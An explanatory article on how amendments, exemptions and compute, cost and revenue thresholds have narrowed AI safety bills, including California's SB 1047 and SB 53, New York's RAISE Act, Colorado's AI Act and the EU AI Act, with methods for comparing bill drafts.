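# How exemptions, thresholds and definitions have weakened AI safety bills, and how to detect it

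## What can weaken an AI bill, and how bills are amended

AI safety bills are proposed laws that put duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent harm from their systems. The European Union, Colorado, California and New York have all enacted such laws since 2024, and the US Congress has drafts of its own. Legislators rewrite these bills many times before the text is final. Many of the rewrites fix faults, but some exclude companies, systems or events that the sponsor set out to regulate, without changing the bill's title or stated purpose.

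A few added words can weaken a bill. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the state about "critical safety incidents". These can include the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief can use to run it without the developer's safeguards. In July 2025 the bill counted any unauthorized access to the weights, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. By the next hearing, on 11 September, legislators had added the words "that results in death or bodily injury". As a result, if a company finds that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model, but nobody has been hurt so far, it no longer has to report the theft under that heading. The committee listed the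 change among several that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

### The parts of a bill

To understand an AI safety bill, the reader needs to know who must comply, for which systems, which event triggers a duty, what the duty is, who is exempt, how the state enforces the duty and when it starts. The bill's reach is the set of companies, systems and events to which its duties apply, after exemptions.

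New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a convenient example because an early State Senate print, S6953-A, has all of these parts in seven pages. It applied to "large developers", companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, including at least one that cost more than $5 million. In US bills, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This print added a cost test of $100 million and included models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

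Before releasing a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (roughly, 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). After a "safety incident", it had 72 hours to tell the state. An independent auditor had to check compliance every year. Universities were exempt for academic research. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The act was to take effect ninety days after it became law.

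A company owes a duty only if it meets the tests for company, system and event, so narrowing any one of them can exempt it. Changing one definition can also affect several provisions. "Critical harm" is used in the definition of a safety incident, the contents of the safety protocol, the ban on risky releases and the protection for whistleblowers. If legislators had raised the 100 in that definition to 1,000, all four would have covered less, but a reader comparing them with the earlier draft would have seen no change in their wording.

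The remaining parts of a bill can weaken it without changing whom it covers. SB 53 covers the largest developers but sets no standard for their safety work. They must explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which in US frontier bills means risks of mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage. Start dates also matter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was due to take effect in February 2026, then in June 2026. The state replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply with it.

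### Thresholds, exemptions and definitional carve-outs

Suppose a bill contains this clause: "A developer shall report the theft of any model's weights within 72 hours." Suppose also that a company called Alder is four years old, has revenue of $80 million a year, and licenses a very capable model to other businesses. Under this clause, Alder must report any theft of the model's weights.

A threshold is a number above which a duty begins. Adding "with annual revenue above $500 million" after "developer" would exclude Alder. An exemption is a clause that releases a named group or activity that the bill would otherwise cover. Adding "This section does not apply to companies less than five years old" would also exclude Alder. A definitional carve-out is a definition worded so that some cases never count as covered, with no exemption stated. For example, the definitions, some pages before the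 reporting clause, could say that "developer" means a company that offers a model to the public under its own name. Alder sells only to businesses, so it would have no duty to report a theft, even though the reporting clause had not changed.

Each edit has the same result for Alder, but some are harder to find than others. A search for "does not apply" turns up the exemption. The threshold is easy to see, but to understand its effect, a reader has to know the revenue of every company that trains such models. To catch the definition, a reader has to know how the industry sells its products. The edits also differ in how long they help Alder. It will certainly outgrow the age limit, and will outgrow the revenue limit if it does well, but it can stay outside the definition for as long as it likes, and competitors can rearrange their sales to fall outside it too.

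The RAISE print explicitly exempted universities but not government bodies. However, it defined a "large developer" as a "person", and its definition of "person" listed individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". A state laboratory that trained a frontier model would therefore apparently have fallen outside the act.

### What counts as hollowing

From here on, "hollowing" means narrowing a bill so that it no longer covers cases it was written to deal with, while its stated purpose stays. Both parts of this definition need evidence. The first requires evidence of what the bill was for, preferably from a document that predates the bargaining. For the RAISE Act, that document is a memo in which its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, listed four things that AI laboratories should do. In *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026),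 the legislative tracking firm MultiState checked the final law against that list and found that it kept the safety plan and the incident reports but dropped the outside review and the whistleblower protection. Deleting a clause does not always remove the protection, however. Bores's office argued that New York labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section, and if that is right, the deletion made little difference.

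Clarifying a clause, by contrast, makes it easier to tell which cases it covers without changing them. SB 53, for example, gained a sentence that lets a developer publish its required transparency report as part of a larger document about the model. But officials also use the word for changes of substance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, when signing the RAISE Act, wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement on clarifications. The agreed text aligned the definitions with California's and lowered the casualty figure for a covered risk from 100 to 50, which widens the law. It also dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines to a tenth, and both of these are changes of substance,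 whatever their merits.

Amendments meant to make a bill proportionate remove some cases, or lighten their duties, on the ground that the burden outweighs the danger. In July 2025 the California committee added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It added independent audits in the same package, so it was hardly trying to gut the bill. The argument for the revenue test assumes that small developers pose small risks. The July draft allowed for this being wrong by requiring the attorney general to report to the legislature with a proposal if they found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators later raised the revenue figure to $500 million.

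A legislature can also weaken a law by openly repealing it. Colorado's 2026 law "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions with new requirements, according to the official summary on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page. This may weaken protection more than any quiet edit could, but it is not hollowing, because the legislature put the replacement in the summary, where voters and reporters could read it. The same is true of a weaker successor bill when the change is disclosed. The California committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", the vetoed SB 1047, in the opening paragraphs of its analysis.

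SB 1047 is also the best argument for narrowing a bill. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, and to undergo annual outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 asks for much less and has been law since 2025. A sponsor who gives up a third of a bill to save the rest may have made a good trade, and a vague duty that companies cannot interpret protects few people. Evidence that a bill shrank is therefore not enough to show that the changes made it worse.

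The first draft of a bill is not always the broadest. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower bill and that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, broadened it that summer. The final law is broader than the February text but narrower than the July text.

### Where the text changes

Each legislature has its own points at which wording moves, and they differ in how much of a record they leave.

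In the European Union, the Commission (the executive) writes the proposal. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position with their own amendments. The three then settle the final wording in a trilogue, a series of closed talks, so outsiders can easily compare the opening positions but cannot see the trades between them. For the AI Act, this took from the proposal in April 2021 to a deal in December 2023. The same process can amend a law already passed. A 2026 amendment, summarized by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (those subject to the act's main safety duties because of how they are used) and redefined the "safety component" that makes some products high-risk.

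Policy committees are the first to amend California bills, and they publish analyses of the amendments. Bills that would cost the state more than a set amount then go to the appropriations committees' "suspense file", where members decide on hundreds of bills in one sitting, without testimony and usually without giving reasons. A committee can require amendments there as a condition of passing a bill. The governor can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot edit it, so any bargaining over what the governor will accept must happen before the final vote.

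A bill can be substantially amended a week before it passes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly amended SB 53 on the floor on 5 September. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing that followed, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains that the bill returned to the committee under Assembly Rule 77.2 because the floor changes had "substantially amended" it. She allowed two witnesses a side, two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate agreed the next day. The committee's analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, so a list of supporters from that week may describe support for an older text. The Senate's earlier 37–0 vote is even weaker evidence of support for the final text, because senators voted before Wiener expanded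 the bill in July.

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. In a chapter amendment, the governor signs the original bill and legislators then enact a second one containing the governor's changes. MultiState reports that Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law before Bores negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original in December 2025. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the second bill, S8828, passed the Senate in January and the Assembly in March. Hochul signed it on 27 March, so for three months the law on the books differed from the version already agreed.

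In Congress, sponsors often circulate a discussion draft before introducing a bill. A draft has no bill number, and there is no recorded vote on the changes made between draft and bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also covered topics such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with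 improving the bill. Formal amendment begins at the markup, the committee's drafting session. In August, Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup in September and hoped to add to the bill there. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

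The table gives the main bills and the texts to compare. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's new start date.

| Bill | First draft | Final text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Adopted 2024; amended 2026 | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
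| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Introduced early 2025; broadened July 2025 | Amended 5 September 2025; signed 29 September | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduced 2025 | Passed June 2025; signed December 2025; rewritten by S8828, March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Introduced 2024 | Signed May 2024; replaced by SB 26-189, signed 14 May 2026 | Repealed before its duties began; the new law's duties start 1 January 2027 |
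| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | None yet; introduced 23 July 2026 | Not enacted; had not reached the House floor by 17 September |

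## Collecting the drafts and comparing them: California's SB 1047

To find out whether legislators narrowed a bill, a reader first needs every official version of it, in order. Comparing only the first draft and the final text would miss a clause added in June and removed in August. The versions in between also show when the text changed and which committee had the bill at the time. SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went through twelve versions in seven months. The committees that handled it explained many of their amendments in writing, and one of the companies it would have regulated listed its demands in a letter that is now public.

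### Where to find the versions

California's Legislature posts every version of a bill on its bill information site, with a tool that marks the words added or deleted between versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the versions by date. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate amended it five times between 20 March and 16 May, and the Assembly five more times between 5 June and 22 August. The enrolled text, which went to the governor, is dated 3 September. California also numbers the versions at the foot of each page, counting down from 99. The enrolled text is number 88, so a complete set has twelve files.

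The official site is a more reliable source than a copy. One online copy of the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) has lost its strikethrough marks. Deleted and new words run together, so the standard developers must meet reads "reasonably exclude the possibility provide reasonable assurance".

On the New York Senate's site, each amended version of a bill keeps the original number and gains a letter, so S6953-A follows S6953. Chapter amendments have their own bill numbers, so anyone reading the RAISE Act also needs S8828. Congress.gov has a bill's text from introduction onwards but not discussion drafts, which sponsors release themselves. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, has the Commission's proposal and the adopted act, while the Council's public register has the national governments'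 drafts and their agreed position.

Committee analyses also give the reasons for changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, includes the full bill with the changes marked and a list of further changes that Wiener had promised. One was to restructure the enforcement provisions, which helps explain a change made in August.

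An analysis can also identify drafting errors. The February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and a company could have argued that this exempted a model trained in 2025. In a footnote to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), committee staff explained that the words had stayed in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

Some of the record is missing, including the talks over the suspense file, where the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on 6 May by seven votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 19 August notes that the Chief Clerk keeps that day's amendments and supplies them on request, but the amendments don't include the reasons for the changes. In Brussels, trilogue negotiators work from tables that set the three institutions'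 positions beside a draft compromise, and outsiders often see these only through leaks or formal requests for access.

Letters to legislators are also hard to find, because the bill's page does not include them. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted on their own site a 19 August letter from members of Congress to the Assembly's Speaker. The members credited the latest amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still objected to the bill's underlying design.

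### Reading a comparison

A comparison of two versions of SB 1047 can show hundreds of changes. For each one, the reader should note which part of the bill it touches (company, system, event, duty, exemption, enforcement or start date) and whether it makes the bill cover or require more, less or the same. If the change is to a defined term, the reader should also check every clause in the bill that uses that term.

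The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), opens with findings about the bill's purpose, including a concern that AI could help create weapons of mass destruction. The enrolled text has the same findings, word for word, so comparing the opening pages doesn't show how the bill changed.

It can be hard to tell from the wording of a change whether it strengthens or weakens a bill. In the February version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A model with this status was exempt from most of the bill's duties. In an April version, the California Legislature changed the digest so that the bill would "authorize" rather than "require" developers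 to make the determination. Changing "must" to "may" usually weakens a bill, but here a developer that skipped the determination was subject to all the duties.

On 5 June, legislators weakened the test, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". A developer now needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model would be safe, and under a new definition, this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee proposed deleting the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained that developers could not assess a model that did not exist yet. The committee shared this concern, and also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener accepted the deletion at the hearing, which made the bill stronger.

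The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also closed two loopholes in the bill's definitions. The definition of "developer" left out any "computing cluster", and the committee asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. The bill exempted "derivative models" from most duties and defined them to include unmodified copies, so a company could have avoided those duties by copying its model to other machines and releasing the copy. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives.

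### Which models the bill covered

In February, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if a developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much computing. The performance test mattered because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. By May, legislators had tied the test to what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so a model trained in 2027 with 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted if it was as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26.

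On 5 June, legislators deleted the performance test and added a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the developer reasonably assessed the computing cost, at average cloud prices, to be more than $100 million. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this the big change and said it "severely weakens" the bill. The bill no longer covered equally capable models that took less computing, and the cost test would exclude more models as computing got cheaper. If the price halved, so that 10^26 operations cost $50 million, the bill would apply only above 2 × 10^26 operations. The $100 million threshold would also rise with inflation every year.

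The committee's June amendments let the state update the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost test. The committee acknowledged that if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap to train and proved dangerous, covering them might require a new law.

The argument for the cost test is that it gives companies certainty, because they know their budget before training but not how a model will score on benchmarks. Opponents had also complained that a shifting threshold could cover startups. The committee stressed that the bill would affect only models costing over $100 million, and estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold.

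Nearly every operative clause uses the term "covered model", so the change narrowed the duties on shutdown, safety plans, audits and incident reports. Whistleblower protection in the enrolled text is a partial exception because it extends to employees who report dangers from any AI model, but only if their company develops a covered model.

Legislators also changed the rules on fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data). Someone who fine-tunes a model heavily enough becomes responsible for the result in place of the original developer. On 5 June the threshold was 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model, and later that month it became 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted whether the original developer could guarantee a model's safety under fine-tuning up to that threshold. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after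 50 to 100 training examples. Those examples amount to about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), whereas GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, according to a leaked estimate.

In August, legislators added a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for open-source developers, because anyone who spent less would have no obligations. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

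The floor also appears in the definition of "covered model derivative", where it has a different effect. Under the June text, a derivative included any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The enrolled text includes such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so this part of the definition covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $30 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative under this part, even though a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

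The word "derivative" appears in the bill's ban on risky releases, its duty to install safeguards and its definition of a safety incident, so the scope of all three depends on what counts as one. The enrolled text fills some of the gap by counting copies combined with other software as derivatives, in a separate paragraph, and by requiring the developer's safety plan to address later modifications of every kind. Calvin did not mention this effect of the floor, and it may have been a drafting slip.

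### Duties, oversight and penalties

The February text required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. In August, this became a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The change moved the standard from the result to the developer's conduct, so a company that did what a sensible developer would have done has met it even if its model turns out to be dangerous.

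Calvin noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law, so courts would have known how to apply it. The enrolled text listed factors for them to consider, including how a developer's plan compared with those of its competitors, a comparison that would help little if all the plans were poor. The new standard did not apply to the ban on releases, so a developer still could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful it had been.

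The Frontier Model Division would have been a new state office that reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of them and of incident reports, wrote safety guidance and accredited auditors. The August amendments removed it from the bill. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead have handled the guidance, the computing thresholds and the rules for auditors, under a board expanded from five members to nine. Developers would have sent their compliance statements and incident reports to the attorney general. The amended bill didn't require any agency to publish anonymized incident reports, so the public would have learned less about near misses.

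The change to penalties shows why the older version should be read as carefully as the new one. The February text let courts grant injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but let them impose a civil penalty for any violation. The enrolled text drops the condition on injunctions and limits civil penalties to violations that cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or create an imminent risk to public safety. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing to train a model, never writes a safety plan, and has no accident. Under the February text it could have owed 10 percent of its development costs, excluding labor, or at least $10 million. Under the enrolled text the attorney general could ask a court to make it write the plan, but could not fine it unless the missing plan itself created an imminent risk.

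Other changes strengthened the bill. The February text required developers to give their safety plans only to the Division. The enrolled text made them publish the plans and the auditors' reports, with redactions allowed for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and gave the attorney general access to the unredacted versions. Outside audits, which were optional in February, became compulsory every year from 2026. The Government Operations Agency had to write binding rules for auditors by the start of 2027, whereas the Division could have issued only guidance. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could face a penalty. However, the enrolled text weakened the audits by dropping the June text's requirement that developers get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model from 2028 onwards.

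Legislators also tightened an exception for public information. The early versions counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could have used a knife. In June the committee limited the exception to harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The enrolled text also requires that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model. In Calvin's example, the exception would no longer protect a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon.

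Calvin wrote the overview before the amended text appeared, and it does not list every change. Only a comparison of the two texts would reveal the change to the provision on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The June text counted mass casualties, or $500 million in damage, from such attacks as a critical harm. The enrolled text requires that the model conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. A model that only helped an attacker choose a target might therefore fall outside this provision, although a general clause on other grave harms might still apply.

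### Anthropic's two letters

SB 1047 would have applied to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a list of changes. It proposed that the state require developers to publish safety plans without prescribing their content, and hold a company liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic had needed months to write its own policy and still found many ambiguities when first applying it.

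The argument against this is that liability comes after the harm. The Assembly privacy committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

The letter contained fifteen requests, which the table compares with the enrolled text.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Enrolled text | Result |
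|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties for developers' safety violations need harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not | Partly granted |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Included | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division gone; agency can update thresholds, issue guidance and set audit rules | Partly granted |
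| Delete the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Deleted | Granted |
| Delete the duty on cloud providers to check customers' identities | Kept | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | Also covers unreasonable risks from any model | Refused |
| Relax the demand for exact, reproducible tests before training | Test records due before release, but others must be able to repeat the tests | Partly granted |
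| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before release | Use for "reasonable evaluation" allowed | Granted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Granted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm"; delete the general clause on other harms | No such exclusion; general clause kept | Refused |
| Publish redacted plans in place of filing them with the Division | Publication required, with access for the attorney general | Granted |
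| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors can rely on the developer's internal process, but still cannot retaliate | Partly granted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing test | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Deletion no longer named; courts can order any appropriate relief | Partly granted |
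| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | 72 hours kept | Refused |

By this count, legislators granted five requests, partly granted six and refused four. A partly granted request can still be far from what the bill says. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the fine-tuning threshold Anthropic proposed would have been $50 million, five times the bill's $10 million.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now likely outweighed the drawbacks, but was not certain. It still objected to provisions including the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules, and it worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. Legislators amended the bill again the next day, so the letter describes a slightly older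 text than the one that passed.

The final bill's penalties were narrower than those Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a safety plan, even if nobody had been hurt. In the enrolled text, the state's main remedy for that failure is an injunction.

These matches do not prove that Anthropic caused the changes. Wiener had promised in June, before the July letter, to restructure enforcement, and other opponents had raised some of the same objections.

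### The veto

The bill became more contentious as it moved through the Legislature, even though several later amendments narrowed it. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, before legislators added the cost test. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9.

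Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by their cost and computing power and ignored their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his further objection that the bill did not consider whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments".

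thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that regulating uses would not work if developers could build unsafe models in the first place, because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users. On this view, the law has to apply when a company trains a model, and at that point the company knows the model's size but cannot yet measure its capabilities.

The amendments made the bill more open to Newsom's criticism. The February text would have covered a cheaper model if it matched the performance of the largest ones, but legislators deleted that test in June. Restoring it would have answered only part of his objection, because the test used benchmarks for general-purpose models. A small model built only to design proteins would have scored badly on them and stayed outside the bill, however dangerous it was.

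Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. Covering small specialized models would have extended the bill to many more companies, including the startups that the $100 million test was meant to reassure.

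## Counting who is covered: compute, cost, revenue and spending thresholds

Newsom objected that SB 1047 judged models by their cost and computing power. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act still use a computing test but change the tests that go with it. California and New York now use revenue instead of training cost, and the federal bill combines revenue with spending on AI. These numbers stand in for things that are harder to measure, such as how dangerous a model is or how much regulation its developer can afford. To judge a threshold, a reader needs to know what counts towards the number, whether a developer must meet one test or several to be covered, and who can change the figure later.

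### Computing power

Training adjusts a model's weights through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold applies to the total. For the most common kind of large language model, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation in its guidelines on the AI Act:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in US bills.

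Drafters like this test because a developer can estimate the total before training, when it books the hardware. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do but considers it the most suitable test at present. The US figure, 10^26 operations, dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the order required companies above that figure to notify the government, test their models for dangerous behavior and secure the weights. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary and argues that researchers have every incentive to get the same results with less compute.

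The research group Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate how much computing went into training models when developers haven't disclosed it. It checked the method on models whose true figures it knew. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. If a developer were that efficient at a larger scale, it could match a typical 10^26 model with about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the US threshold. DeepSeek-V2 had the largest gap in the check, though. The average error was a factor of 2.2, and the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

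A compute test alone would also cover harmless models, such as a very large weather model. US drafters avoid this by covering only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. That definition also leaves out a large model built only to design toxins.

Which computing counts towards the total can matter as much as the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must include fine-tuning and the computing it used to generate private training text, including text it discarded. It can leave out safety testing and, if it made its model by distillation, the training of the larger model whose outputs it used. The guidelines allow its estimate to be off by up to 30 percent.

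SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original training run did not. A small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model still seems to fall outside these texts. In the New York State Assembly (2026) version, for example, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

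### The EU's presumption and its one-third rule

In the EU, the compute threshold creates a presumption that either side can challenge. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video.

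A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It must prove this without relying on its safeguards, and must comply while it waits for a decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This partly answers the objection about efficient training, because a very capable model trained with less compute can still face the full duties. However, the Commission has to notice the model first. It also reads "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might escape the class in a few years, even if the threshold and the model stay the same.

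The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26. The European Commission says few modifications meet this test today and describes it as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a heavy burden.

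The one-third threshold misses small amounts of fine-tuning, which can still change how a model behaves, as the California committee noted about SB 1047. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute and have no obligations as a provider. The Commission still has some discretion, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

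Oddly, the rule can also set a lower threshold for a developer's customers when the developer keeps its computing figures secret. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk. For the model above, this lowers the threshold from 10^26 operations to about 3.3 × 10^24, or about a thirtieth.

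The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compared the consultation draft with the final guidelines and found that the one-third rule now applies only to these outside companies, not to the original provider. This mostly makes the rules stricter for the biggest developers, although it looks like an exemption. Everything a provider later does to its own model counts as work on the same model, so its duties continue and the computing keeps adding up. A provider that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 3 × 10^24 of fine-tuning has crossed the EU threshold.

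### New York's cost test and distilled models

A cost test measures what a developer paid for computing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Only the final training run counted, priced at average US cloud rates. A lab could spend $2 billion on staff, experiments and failed runs and still be exempt if its final run cost $90 million. Like SB 1047's cost test, this one would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper, though its threshold, unlike SB 1047's, did not rise with inflation.

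The passed version also covered some distilled models, and legislators had already changed that part twice before the governor's amendments. The New York State Senate's first print counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever it cost. An early Senate text had the $5 million figure in its definition of "large developer", beside the test of $100 million in total spending. By the final print, the $5 million figure had moved into the definition of a distilled frontier model.

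Moving the $5 million figure had a small effect. Suppose a company trains a model for $300 million and distils a smaller one from it for $3 million. The early text required a safety protocol for both models, while the passed version required one only for the larger model. Cooley's comparison still uses the early wording, describing the original law as applying to companies that spent more than $5 million on one model. A reader who relied on it would misplace the figure, which is a good reason to check the version that passed.

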